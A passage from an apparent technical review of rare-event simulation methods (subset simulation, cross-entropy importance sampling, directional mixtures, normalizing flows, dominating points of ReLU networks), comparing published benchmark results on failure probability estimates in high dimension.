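| 0.001 | 3.11 | 3.81 | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% | 25 |
| Failure | 5 | 4 | 99% | – |

At the second level, the direction that leads to 99% of failures holds only 0.95% of the probability, so the expected number of the 50 survivors there is below one. If there are none, the formula gives an estimate about 110 times too low. If there is one, the estimate is about twice the true value. No run can get the share right, because each survivor represents 2% of the population.

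Experiments show the same split. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 100 runs of subset simulation on this example, with 500 particles per level. In 77 runs, no particles reached the neighbourhood of the design point, and the estimates were far too low. The other 23 estimates tended to be too high. The average of all 100 was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is fairly accurate, but hardly any single run came close to the true probability. At this rate, a user who ran the method three times would have a 46% chance of missing that neighbourhood every time.

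Kanjilal and Bect repeated the experiment with 10,000 runs at each of several population sizes. With 4,000 particles per level, subset simulation used about 29,000 calls per run. The average estimate was within about 2% of the true value, but the coefficient of variation was 0.92. Plain Monte Carlo would have had a coefficient of variation of about 1.03 with the same number of calls, so subset simulation had almost no advantage on this example.

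The cross-entropy method makes the same error, and the error is harder to detect. When Kinnear and DiazDelaO spread the two variables over 100 inputs, the improved version of the method gave an average of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, almost exactly the probability of the minor region, with a coefficient of variation of 0.24. Sequential importance sampling, a relative of subset simulation that uses a smooth failure indicator instead of sharp levels, was right on average. Its coefficient of variation was 2.3, so its runs disagreed enough to alert a user who compared several.

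Such a misleading score can arise by accident. Breitung stresses that many different scores describe the same failure region. They all give the same design point, but the path of subset simulation depends on the score. Suppose a system fails when either x₁ > 5 or x₂ < −4, and the score is the larger of x₁ − 5 and −x₂ − 4. Splitting then moves toward the region x₂ < −4, which contains 99% of the failures. An engineer who recorded the x₂ margin in millimetres and the other in centimetres would multiply −x₂ − 4 by ten. The failure region would stay the same, but at the second level only 0.95% of the probability would lie in the direction of x₂ < −4, as in Breitung's example. A simple precaution is therefore to put the margins of different components on a comparable scale, for instance by dividing each margin by its standard deviation in the first population.

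In another of Breitung's examples, a valley separates the origin from the main failure region, so a particle's score has to get worse before it can improve. Kinnear and DiazDelaO found that sequential importance sampling did badly on this example even with two inputs. The improved cross-entropy method succeeded with two inputs, but with 100 inputs its coefficient of variation over 100 runs was 9.95, the value that results when one run supplies nearly all of the average and the other 99 return almost nothing.

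### Replies to the counterexamples

Breitung also argued that subset simulation would underestimate p when there are several equally important failure regions. The example was the score |x₁x₂| − 15, which has four symmetric failure regions. Only nine of 50 runs found all four, while 29 found three, eleven found two and one found a single region. Kanjilal and Bect tested the same score with a threshold of 12. Subset simulation again missed regions, but with 4,000 particles per level the average estimate over 10,000 runs was 1.38 × 10⁻⁶, compared with a true value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. Breitung's objection is therefore wrong about the estimate of p, for the same reason as in the two-sided example. It is still valid for an engineer who wants to know every way a structure can fail.

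For the harder case, where the regions differ, Kanjilal and Bect propose directional subset simulation. It divides the input space into bins, each a set of directions from the origin, and gives every bin its own sequence of levels. It compares particles only with others in the same bin, so a steep score in one direction can't eliminate all the particles in another. On Breitung's first example, with 500 particles per level and well-chosen bins, the typical error fell from a factor of about 80 to about three, with 6% more calls.

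This protection depends on knowing roughly where the regions are. When Kanjilal and Bect placed the boundary between bins so that the main region shared a bin with half of the minor one, the method did no better than ordinary subset simulation. The obvious default, one bin for each combination of signs of the inputs, gives four bins for two inputs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Using bins when they aren't needed also makes the estimate less precise. In the example with four symmetric regions, using four bins raised the coefficient of variation from 0.49 to 0.59, because each bin had fewer particles for estimating its levels.

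Kinnear and DiazDelaO try to discover the regions during the run. Their 2022 method divides the input space based on the samples so far and restarts subset simulation in each part. Their 2026 method, niching importance sampling, runs chains towards failure one at a time and keeps each away from places that earlier chains explored. To decide whether two points belong to the same region, it makes one model call at their midpoint. If the score there is lower than at both points, it treats the points as belonging to different regions. It then fits a mixture to the failing samples. On Breitung's first example with 100 inputs, it estimated a failure probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a coefficient of variation of 0.10, using about 9,400 model calls.

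That is a strong result for a method that uses neither gradients nor prior knowledge of the regions. But the default settings allow about ten starting points, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO acknowledge that the method will almost certainly underestimate p if there are more important regions than that. The method also can't include a region unless its chains find it. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, now includes a note that counterexamples to subset simulation exist.

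### What smoothness alone can guarantee

No sampling method can rule out a failure region it has never visited unless the user knows something more about the score. Bernard and colleagues assume a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the score can change. They divide the d-dimensional cube of inputs into smaller cubes and make one model call at the centre of each. If the score at a centre is far enough from the failure threshold, the limit means that every point in that small cube must be on the same side of the threshold. The algorithm subdivides only the undecided cubes and returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on p.

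The gap between these bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of model calls and d ≥ 2 is the number of inputs. Halving the gap takes twice as many calls with two inputs, 512 times as many with ten, and about 6 × 10²⁹ times as many with a hundred. Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a better rate under their assumptions. A guarantee in high dimension therefore has to rely on structure beyond the system's smoothness.

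### Finding every design point of a neural network

For neural networks, the structure is available because the user can read all the weights. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to find a complete set of locally most probable failing inputs, called dominating points. In standard normal coordinates, each dominating point a defines the half-space of all x for which a·x ≥ ‖a‖². The set is complete when every failing input lies in at least one of these half-spaces and each dominating point is the failing input nearest the origin within its half-space. The linear example has one dominating point and the two-sided example has two.

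The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions with unit variances, one centred at each dominating point. A short calculation shows why completeness matters. For a single component centred at a, the weight is exp(‖a‖²/2 − a·x), and within its half-space this is at most exp(−‖a‖²/2). With r components, no failing input can therefore have a weight above

r × exp(−‖a₁‖²/2),

where a₁ is the dominating point nearest the origin. In the two-sided example, this limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 12 times p. The weights of 10¹⁵ have become impossible. Irrelevant inputs cancel out of the weights, as in the linear example.

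To find the points, Bai and colleagues solve a series of optimisation problems:

1. Find the failing input nearest the origin.
2. Exclude its half-space and find the nearest failing input among those that remain.
3. Continue until no failing input lies outside the excluded half-spaces.

In the last step, the solver shows that no solution remains, which proves that the proposal covers every failure region, however small. A sampling method can't provide this proof.

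This works because many networks are piecewise linear. A rectified linear unit, the most common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function. Bai and colleagues represent each unit's state by a variable that is either zero or one, and express the network as linear constraints on these variables and the inputs. Minimising the distance from the origin under these constraints is a mixed-integer programme, for which specialised solvers exist. The same approach covers convolutional layers, pooling layers and random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees.

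Their theorem applies to normal inputs and any piecewise linear model with finitely many pieces. As the failure threshold rises, p shrinks exponentially, while the relative second moment of the estimate grows at most polynomially. This is a strong guarantee as failures become rarer, but it holds for a fixed model with a fixed number of inputs. It doesn't limit the number of dominating points, and each requires another optimisation. A system that fails when any one of its d inputs is too large or too small has 2d dominating points, or about 300,000 for an ImageNet picture.

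The main obstacle is the search. The number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but mixed-integer quadratic programming is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A network with 1,000 rectified linear units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on–off patterns, and the solver has to eliminate nearly all of them in bulk. Bai and colleagues demonstrate the method on a classification model from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Large image classifiers have millions of units, so an exact search is in general infeasible for them. If the solver stops early, the points it has found still make a reasonable proposal, but they are no longer proven to cover the failure region.

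### An upper bound from a learned failure region

A driving simulator has no formula that a solver could use to find dominating points, so *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) approximates the simulator's failure region with a neural network. The method first collects safe and failing inputs with any rare-event sampler, such as splitting or the cross-entropy method, and trains the network to separate them. It then finds the dominating points of the network's failure region and estimates that region's probability by importance sampling.

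The classifier will make mistakes, and it is hard to work out how an error rate on training data affects an estimate of a tiny probability. Arief and colleagues avoid this difficulty by aiming for an upper bound. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* defines a relaxed efficiency certificate, which an estimator p̂ satisfies if

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ

for a chosen tolerance ε and error probability δ, with a sample size that grows roughly like ln(1/p). Going from p = 10⁻⁶ to p = 10⁻¹² would then take about twice as many samples. The ordinary certificate also limits overestimates, whereas the relaxed one allows any amount of upward bias. For a safety assessment, that is the right side to err on. Arief and Bai (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, develop the same framework and also apply it to driving algorithms.

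An estimator that always returns one would satisfy the certificate, so the certificate's value depends on how tightly the learned region fits around the true one. The learned region must also contain nearly all of the true failure probability, or the estimate may not be an upper bound. If the first stage misses a failure region entirely, a classifier trained only on its samples may label that region safe, and the second stage can't correct the mistake. The user then needs a reason to believe that the learned region errs on the side of including too much, even where there are no samples. For example, a driving scenario that ends in a crash might be known to still end in one if the other car braked harder.

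## Can importance sampling be repaired for high dimension?

The cross-entropy method fails in high dimension mainly because it must estimate a covariance matrix with about d²/2 distinct entries for d inputs. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, isolated this cause on a linear score with up to 60 inputs and a failure probability of 0.00135. The standard method was already very inaccurate at about 15 inputs, and the improved version failed soon after 25. The method stayed accurate throughout when they supplied the true covariance matrix and estimated only the mean, but it still got worse as d grew when they supplied the true mean and estimated the covariance matrix. Most repairs therefore limit the ways in which the proposal can differ from the input distribution.

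### Separating direction from distance

Any input x is a distance r = ‖x‖ from the origin multiplied by a direction u, a point on the unit sphere. For standard normal inputs the two are independent. All directions are equally likely, and r is close to √d. In 2016, Wang and Song built a cross-entropy method on this geometry. It draws directions from a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, each with a density on the sphere proportional to

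exp(κ ν·u),

where ν is the preferred direction and κ controls how tightly the draws cluster around it. Uribe and colleagues note that the method needs many samples and gets worse when there are few inputs. The 2019 paper by Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub therefore added a Nakagami distribution for the distance, a two-parameter family that includes the exact distribution of r for standard normal inputs. Each component of the mixture then has d + 2 free parameters, or 102 for a hundred inputs, compared with 5,150 for a normal distribution. Chiron and co-authors (2023) use elliptical distributions, which also allow the sphere to be stretched. This makes the proposal more flexible, but an unrestricted stretch brings back a full covariance matrix.

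On the linear example, this changes less than it seems to. At a fixed distance r, a normal proposal centred at μ with unit variances has a density over directions u proportional to exp(r μ·u), which is a von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ = r‖μ‖. A single component therefore behaves much like a shifted normal with unit variances. Fitting it still requires estimating the direction ν, so the learning sample should grow roughly in proportion to d.

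The gain is larger when failure depends on distance from the origin. The earlier system has 1,000 inputs and fails when the input point is more than 35.0 from the origin. A normal proposal centred at a design point did not work for this system, but a proposal with uniform directions and distances near 35 needs only several hundred calls for a 10% error.

Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and colleagues (2023), in *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling*, compared von Mises–Fisher–Nakagami mixtures with an autoencoder, a learned proposal described below. Their first problem has 100 inputs and four failure regions. Failure occurs when the sum of all inputs, or the sum of the first half minus the sum of the second half, is more than 3.5 standard deviations from zero. The second problem is an oscillator with a slightly nonlinear spring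 and a random load described by 200 inputs. It fails if the displacement after two seconds is above 0.1 m or below −0.06 m.

| Problem | Proposal | Calls per run | Coefficient of variation | Efficiency (plain Monte Carlo = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions, p = 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 components | 200,000 | did not converge | – |
| | 4 components | 50,000 | 31% | 0.2 |
| | 5 components | 50,000 | 7.6% | 3.8 |
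| | Autoencoder | 40,000 | 5.3% | 9.5 |
| Oscillator, p = 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 component | 200,000 | did not converge | – |
| | 2 components | 40,000 | 3.7% | 42 |
| | 3 components | 40,000 | 2.5% | 93 |
| | Autoencoder | 30,000 | 8.7% | 10 |

The number of components mattered most. On the four-region problem, even a mixture with the correct four components did worse than plain Monte Carlo, and adding a fifth cut the error to a quarter. Demange-Chryst and colleagues did not run subset simulation, but its error formula with γ = 3 gives an efficiency of about 4 on the four-region problem and 6 on the oscillator. The directional mixtures would then match subset simulation on the four-region problem and be far more efficient on the oscillator, provided that the user allows enough components.

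### Why untouched directions drop out of the weights

Another repair is to adjust the proposal in only r directions, where r now stands for a number much smaller than d. Rotate the coordinates so that a vector a holds the components of x along the chosen directions and a vector b holds the other d − r. Rotation leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, so its density factorises into f(a)f(b). If the proposal draws a from a new density g and b from the original distribution, the weight is

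w(x) = f(a)f(b) / (g(a)f(b)) = f(a)/g(a).

The factors for b cancel exactly, however many there are. They cancel even if b affects failure, because the score still uses the whole input. A poor choice of directions therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the variance large. The second moment of the estimate is

∫ P(failure | a) f(a)²/g(a) da,

an integral over only r dimensions. If the chosen directions determine failure, P(failure | a) is either zero or one, and g can aim at the failure region as well as it could in a problem with r inputs. Otherwise, some samples with a given a fail and others don't, and the proposal can't tell them apart.

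The directions need not align with the original inputs. Suppose the score is the sum of 1,000 inputs divided by √1000, minus 4.753. This is the linear example after a rotation, so one direction is enough. Shifting only ten of the inputs would miss 99% of the squared length of the required shift and, by the relative entropy law, multiply the required sample size by about 180,000.

### Finding the directions from gradients

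A model call returns one number, while a gradient returns d numbers that show which way the score rises. Uribe and colleagues use gradients in the improved cross-entropy method to find what they call the failure-informed subspace.

1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal and compute the score and its gradient at each.
2. At each input, compute the gradient v of the logarithm of the smooth failure indicator. Average the matrices vvᵀ, using importance weights that include the smooth indicator, to obtain a d × d matrix H.
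3. Find the eigenvectors of H and order them by eigenvalue, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. A large eigenvalue marks a direction in which the indicator changes steeply.
4. Keep the smallest number r of directions for which ½(λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d) is below a tolerance ε.
5. Fit a normal distribution to the weighted samples in those r directions, and leave the others standard normal.

The rule in step 4 comes from a theorem that gives half the sum of the discarded eigenvalues as an upper bound on the relative entropy between the target and its best approximation that differs from the input distribution in only r directions. With ε = 0.01, the value used in the tests, ignoring the remaining directions raises the required sample size by about 1%. The bound applies to the smooth indicator, not the sharp one, whose logarithm has no usable gradient. It also assumes the exact H, which the method has to estimate, and doesn't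 cover the error from fitting a normal distribution within the subspace.

On a linear score with 2, 358 and 1,000 inputs, the method's error did not depend on the number of inputs or on p, which went down to 10⁻¹⁰. The method kept one direction every time, while a quadratic score with up to 1,000 inputs needed two.

A more realistic test was a steel plate with a hole, pulled from one side by a random load. The steel's stiffness varied randomly from place to place, which took 868 inputs to describe, and the plate failed if the stress at a point near the hole exceeded 320 megapascals. With 100 samples per round, Uribe and colleagues used an average of 2,396 model calls and 675 gradients to reach a coefficient of variation of 5%. Subset simulation used 16,200 calls and had a coefficient of variation of 21.5%. It would need about 300,000 calls to reach 5%, roughly a hundred times Uribe and colleagues'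 calls and gradients combined.

This advantage depends on gradients that take little computation. For the plate, the adjoint method obtained all 869 derivatives from about one extra solution of the equations. Computing the 675 gradients by finite differences would take about 587,000 calls, and subset simulation would then be about twice as efficient. Once the subspace is known, more samples can improve the estimate without further gradients, so the smallest sample per round was the best choice here for users whose gradients take a lot of computation.

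Uribe and colleagues also quote a rule of thumb that estimating H takes between 2r ln d and 10r ln d gradients. For r = 4, that is at most about 270 gradients per round with 869 inputs and 480 with 150,528. If the rule held for an image classifier whose failures depended on only four directions, the size of the image would hardly affect the number of gradients needed, but they tested no problem with more than 1,000 inputs.

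### One direction without gradients

El Masri and colleagues avoid gradients by using a direction that the cross-entropy method computes anyway, the mean of the weighted elite samples. They estimate the variance along this direction and set it to one in all others. If m is the unit vector along the mean and v the estimated variance, the covariance matrix is

Σ = I + (v − 1)mmᵀ.

This leaves d + 1 parameters and needs no extra model calls. The choice makes sense for a single failure region, because the mean points towards it and failing inputs vary much less than usual in that direction. With two regions on opposite sides, the mean's direction is meaningless.

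For a linear score with the threshold three standard deviations out, the fitted variance along the mean is about 0.07, low enough to make the estimator's variance infinite in theory. Still, the average estimate over 100 runs was within 1% of the true probability for 30, 100 and 300 inputs.

The standard and improved cross-entropy methods with a full covariance matrix did not converge on any problem in the next table. El Masri and colleagues measured the last two columns over 100 runs of about 8,000 calls each. The columns for plain Monte Carlo and subset simulation come from the error formulas for the same number of calls, with γ = 3 for subset simulation.

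| Problem | Inputs | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Subset simulation | One direction, standard | One direction, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 300 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 30% | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| Modified Ackley function | 200 | 1.72 × 10⁻³ | 27% | 17% | 27% | 9% |
| Parabola | 300 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 66% | 22% | 88% | 29% |
| Credit portfolio | 252 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 354% | 32% | 60% | 110% |

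The projection clearly improves the cross-entropy method, but the standard version was a weak baseline. It was no better than plain Monte Carlo on the Ackley function, a rippled surface used to test optimisation algorithms, and worse on the parabola. The improved version would beat subset simulation on the first two problems and lose on the other two, but this comparison relies on a formula for subset simulation that is only a rough guide, especially for a portfolio whose score is a count of losses.

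Fitting a separate variance for each input, with no correlations, was competitive up to about 100 inputs and sometimes more accurate, but it deteriorated faster beyond that. On the portfolio with 252 inputs, the standard version of this method did not converge, and the improved version's average estimate was 95% too low. A single direction chosen from the samples made better use of the data than hundreds of directions fixed in advance.

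The parabola example shows the effect of a poor direction. The system fails when x₁ > 3 + 3x₂², a region that is narrow in x₂. The mean lies along x₁ by symmetry, so the method keeps the variance of x₂ at one, although the best value is 0.044. When El Masri and colleagues replaced the 3 in front of x₂² with 25, the standard version no longer converged. This may be partly due to the stopping rule, which requires 10% of the samples to fall in the failure region. Even the best proposal of this form would put only about 9% in the narrower region. A looser rule might have produced a usable estimate.

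### Proposals learned by neural networks

A variational autoencoder describes each d-dimensional input by a few hidden numbers; Demange-Chryst and colleagues used two. An encoder network learns to compress inputs to these numbers, and a decoder network turns any pair of them into a normal distribution over inputs, with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. Drawing a random pair and then an input from the resulting normal distribution gives a very flexible proposal, in effect an infinite mixture of normal distributions. They trained the autoencoder within the cross-entropy method, weighting each sample in the training objective by its importance weight.

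The trained distribution's density is an integral over the hidden numbers and has no closed form. Estimating it by averaging over random pairs would bias the estimate of the failure probability, even if the density estimate were unbiased, because the density is in the denominator of the weight. Demange-Chryst and colleagues instead draw 1,000 pairs once and use the equally weighted mixture of their 1,000 normal distributions as the proposal. This mixture only approximates the trained distribution, but its density can be computed exactly, so importance sampling remains unbiased.

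Training took no model calls beyond the 10,000 that the cross-entropy method made in each round. It took up to five minutes on an ordinary processor, which is negligible if the model is a slow simulator but not if it is a fast neural network. The benefit is that the user does not need to know the number of failure regions, but on the oscillator, a directional mixture with three components was nine times as efficient.

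Normalizing flows avoid the problem with the density because it can be computed exactly. A flow passes a standard normal vector z through a series of invertible functions with adjustable parameters. The density of the result x is the density of z divided by the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to z, and the functions are designed to make this determinant easy to compute. With exact weights, the estimate stays unbiased if the final sample is drawn independently after the flow is fitted and the flow can produce every failing input.

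Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, train a flow through M nested events, as in splitting. They add a few functions for each event and freeze those already trained. Every training pass draws new samples and scores them, so with E passes per event and N samples per pass, the method takes MEN model calls plus those for the final sample. With five events, 20 passes per event and 500 samples per pass, training alone would take 50,000 calls. The training objective also contains the score of each transformed sample, so ordinary gradient training needs the gradient of the score. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) starts from a pretrained flow and samples in the space of the simple variables z.

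*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) presents a method that needs only scores. It builds the proposal distribution by passing several normal distributions through one shared flow, and a term in the training objective pushes them apart so that they don't all settle on the same failure region. During training, some samples come from a much broader distribution, which can reveal regions the flow doesn't cover. A run takes 72,000 calls, with 700 rounds of 100 samples and a final sample of 2,000.

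The comparison with subset simulation used a strongly nonlinear score with a failure probability near 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Subset simulation used 50,000 particles per level, which implies about 320,000 score evaluations if it kept a tenth of the particles at each level.

| Inputs | Flow mixture: coefficient of variation | Subset simulation: coefficient of variation | Efficiency of the flow mixture (subset simulation = 1) |
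|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% | 23.4% | about 67 |
| 200 | 10.3% | 25.0% | about 26 |
| 300 | 13.0% | 25.5% | about 17 |

The flow mixture was far more efficient than subset simulation at every problem size, but its error doubled when the number of inputs rose from 100 to 300, while the error of subset simulation barely changed. The mixture reduces the effect of dimension on importance sampling but does not remove it.

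### Does failure depend on only a few directions?

Nearly all this evidence comes from problems where few directions matter, and usually because somebody designed them that way.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Directions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | up to 1,000 | 1, by construction |
| Quadratic score | up to 1,000 | 2, by construction |
| Parabola | up to 300 | 2, by construction |
| Four failure regions | 100 | 2, by construction |
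| Strongly nonlinear score for the flow mixture | up to 300 | 4, by construction |
| Oscillator | 200 | about 1, because the spring is nearly linear |
| Steel plate | 869 | 3 or 4 on average, found by the method |

The plate is the best evidence that the assumption can hold in a real model. Stress at one point depends on an average of the stiffness around it, so most of the fine random variation cancels out. Even for the plate, individual runs kept as many as 12 directions, and the number tended to rise as the samples approached failure, where the score became more nonlinear.

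Results are worse when the target differs from the starting distribution in every input. Demange-Chryst and colleagues tried their autoencoder on a 10-dimensional target with two peaks, centred at 2.5 and −2.5 in every coordinate. It found both peaks in 72% of runs, compared with 7% for a mixture of two normal distributions. They don't expect it to work very well on such targets above 20 dimensions, although it worked on the failure problems with 100 and 200 inputs.

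Helal and Elvira tested a case where no small set of fixed directions is enough. One input sets the spread of all the others, and failure depends on that input and on the combined length of the rest. With 51 inputs, an earlier flow method called REIN gave an average estimate 4.5 times too low, with a coefficient of variation of only 3%. The flow mixture's average was within 2% of the true value for up to 101 inputs, with a coefficient of variation of 3%, compared with 15% for subset simulation. A flow can apply nonlinear transformations as well as shifts, and this failure region is simple when described by those two quantities.

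Some failure regions have no such summary. One example is the redundant system that fails only when all 1,000 components fail, with p = 10⁻⁶. Each failing input differs only slightly from an ordinary one in each coordinate, and the differences are spread evenly. By the relative entropy law, the best normal proposal that changes one direction needs about 530,000 samples, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo. Even a normal proposal with the ideal mean and variance for every coordinate needs about 100,000, not counting the calls to find it.

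The failure-informed subspace would at least reveal the problem. The gradient at each input points along the component closest to surviving, and over many inputs every component is the closest for some of them. The eigenvalues of H are then all about equal, and the rule for choosing r keeps nearly every direction. The one-direction projection has no comparable check, so a user without gradients has to compare its estimate with another method's.

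## What do comparisons on engineering problems show?

In 2007, Gerhart Schuëller and Helmut Pradlwarter published an overview of a benchmark exercise on structural systems with many random inputs. Several research groups solved the same problems, each using methods it knew well, which reduced the risk that a method would do badly because of poor tuning. The entries included spherical subset simulation and line sampling, which looks for the failure boundary along parallel lines. The organisers entered line sampling themselves.

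In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, Au, Ching and Beck (2006) applied three versions of subset simulation to three of these problems. The Markov chain version worked on all three. The trajectory-splitting version described earlier, which redraws only the later part of each load, is for problems where failure means that a response exceeds a limit at any time. The hybrid version combines trajectory splitting with Markov chains, so it can also handle structures with uncertain properties. All three versions were effective in high dimension, and those that exploited the structure of the problem saved some computation.

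Trajectory splitting can save only a limited amount of computation. If the response first crosses a level halfway through the record on average, each copy still takes half a simulation. The copies also share the first half of the load with their parent, so they resemble each other.

Recent comparisons mostly come from papers that introduce a new form of importance sampling, and few of them include a well-tuned splitting method. The error formula for subset simulation, with p₀ = 0.1 and γ = 3, is a rough substitute, but it often underestimates the error. In the comparison with flow mixtures, which used a strongly nonlinear score with 100 inputs, the formula predicts an error of about 6% for subset simulation, but the measured error was 23%, a 14-fold difference in efficiency.

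### Smooth levels in place of sharp ones

Sequential importance sampling, which Papaioannou, Papadimitriou and Straub proposed for structural reliability in 2016, is close to splitting despite its name. It replaces the sharp levels with a series of smooth targets,

fⱼ(x) ∝ Φ(s(x)/hⱼ) f(x),

where the width hⱼ shrinks from round to round, as in the improved cross-entropy method. A particle from the previous round gets the weight

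wⱼ(x) = Φ(s(x)/hⱼ) / Φ(s(x)/hⱼ₋₁),

with a denominator of one in the first round. The method copies particles in proportion to their weights and moves the copies with a Markov chain. The average weight in each round estimates the ratio between the normalising constants of two successive targets. The failure probability is the product of these averages and a final correction, the average of 1{s(x) ≥ 0}/Φ(s(x)/hₘ) over the last particles.

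If an indicator of whether the score exceeds tⱼ replaces the smooth function, the method becomes subset simulation, with every weight zero or one and the average weight equal to the fraction of survivors. The input density f cancels out of the smooth weights too, so dimension affects the method only through the Markov chain moves, as in splitting.

Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, quote three results from the 2016 paper. The coefficient of variation was 11% on a two-input problem with a failure probability of 0.0022, 6% on another two-input problem with a failure probability of 0.0042, and 28% on a linear score with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The 2026 paper doesn't give the numbers of model calls, so these results aren't enough to rank the method. By the formula, subset simulation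 would need about 4,400 calls to reach a coefficient of variation of 28% on the linear score.

### Levels that only steer the proposal

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine levels and weights differently. Their method, subset adaptive importance sampling, uses several normal proposals at once and no Markov chains.

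1. Draw the same number of samples from each normal distribution and compute their scores.
2. Take the best samples from each distribution, pool them, and set the next level from the pool. This prevents one distribution from determining the level by itself.
3. Assign each sample to the distribution that has the highest density there.
4. Refit the mean and covariance of each distribution to its own samples above the level, using importance weights.

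The denominator of each weight is the average density of all the proposals, so a sample that is very unlikely under the proposal that produced it doesn't get a huge weight if another proposal covers the same region. When the effective sample size falls below half the number of samples, the method raises the weights to a power below one to even them out. It also blends each new covariance matrix with the old one and adds a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the variance can't collapse to zero in any direction.

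Every round produces an ordinary importance sampling estimate of p, and the final answer is an average of these estimates that gives later rounds more weight. The levels therefore don't enter the estimate, and the method is really a cross-entropy method with a mixture proposal. Like other cross-entropy methods, it depends on the covariance matrix.

Helal and Elvira tested it on the sum of the inputs divided by √d, with a threshold of 3.5 and p = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the average estimate as a multiple of the true value, with the coefficient of variation in brackets.

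| Inputs | Subset adaptive importance sampling | Cross-entropy population Monte Carlo | Subset simulation with one normal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 (1.0%) | 0.97 (46%) | 2.5 (14%) |
| 40 | 0.98 (2.5%) | 1.04 (50%) | 0.47 (24%) |
| 60 | 0.99 (4.2%) | 1.57 (54%) | 0.012 (31%) |
| 80 | 1.08 (5.2%) | 2.08 (62%) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ (50%) |

The last column shows a 2009 variant of subset simulation that replaces the Markov chains with importance sampling from a single normal distribution with a fixed covariance matrix. Helal and Elvira did not run the standard subset simulation of Au and Beck, so the variant's collapse is not evidence about the standard method. The other baseline was also weak. It used at least 100 rounds of 15,000 samples, and plain Monte Carlo with the same 1.5 million calls would have had an error of about 5%.

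The new method took seven to nine rounds, or about 120,000 calls. By the formula, subset simulation with that many calls would have an error of about 5.4% for any number of inputs. The new method is therefore about 28 times as efficient as subset simulation at 20 inputs but only about equally efficient at 80. Its squared error grew 25-fold while the number of inputs grew fourfold, slightly faster than the d² growth one would expect from a method that fits full covariance matrices. At 80 inputs, its average estimate was also 8% too high, more than the reported spread of a single run.

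On a two-input system with four failure regions and p = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, the method had an error of 3.3% using six proposals with 200 samples each per round. Cross-entropy population Monte Carlo found only two of the regions. The single-proposal baseline had an error of 21%, but it apparently drew only 200 samples per round, compared with 1,200 for the method.

Another test had scattered failure regions and a failure probability of 0.073, so failure was not a rare event. Drawing 200 samples from each of 30 proposals in each of five rounds gave an error of 3.4%. Plain Monte Carlo was not among the baselines, but it would have had an error of 2.1% with the same 30,000 calls.

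### Safeguards against a proposal that is too narrow

A cross-entropy proposal can miss a failure region if it narrows too early. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) addresses this by starting with a very wide proposal and narrowing it gradually. The method uses the von Mises–Fisher–Nakagami mixtures described earlier, which treat direction and distance separately, and adds a second, much heavier-tailed distribution for the distance. In the first round, all samples come from the heavy-tailed distribution. Its share then falls towards zero as the width of the smooth failure indicator shrinks. The mixture starts with 20 components, and a penalty in the fit removes the redundant ones, so the user doesn't have to guess the number of failure regions.

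The only method used for comparison was the improved cross-entropy method, with the same mixtures and a fixed number of components. On a problem with two inputs, two failure regions on opposite sides and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, the safe version reached a coefficient of variation of 4.7% with about 4,000 calls, including the initial round. The cross-entropy method's coefficient of variation was 24% with two components and 31% with five, and its average estimates were off by 10% and 22%. By the formula, subset simulation would need about 765,000 calls to match the safe version.

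On a problem with three failure regions, the improved cross-entropy method with three components was off by 24% at the highest threshold, although its coefficient of variation was only 7%. It had missed the third region. The safe version was off by 8% with a coefficient of variation of 15%, which better reflected its error.

The most realistic test was a heat conduction problem in which ten random inputs described a plate's conductivity. The coefficient of variation was 3.5% for the safe version, 4.4% for the improved method with one component, and 30% with three. A user who guessed one component would therefore have done nearly as well as with the safe version. Gao and Karniadakis obtained a reference value of 4.69 × 10⁻⁷ from 50 runs of subset simulation with 2,000 samples per level, and by the formula its error is about 4%. That error is too large to show whether the safe version, whose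 average estimate they report was within 0.6% of the reference, was more accurate than the one-component version, which was within 1.3%.

None of the paper's tests had more than 20 inputs. The paper acknowledges that the heavy tail offers little benefit in high dimension, because nearly all failing inputs then lie in the same thin shell.

Lorek and colleagues address the infinite variance that arises when a fitted normal distribution has a variance below one half. They write the covariance matrix of every component in a mixture as

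Σₖ = LₖLₖᵀ + ½I,

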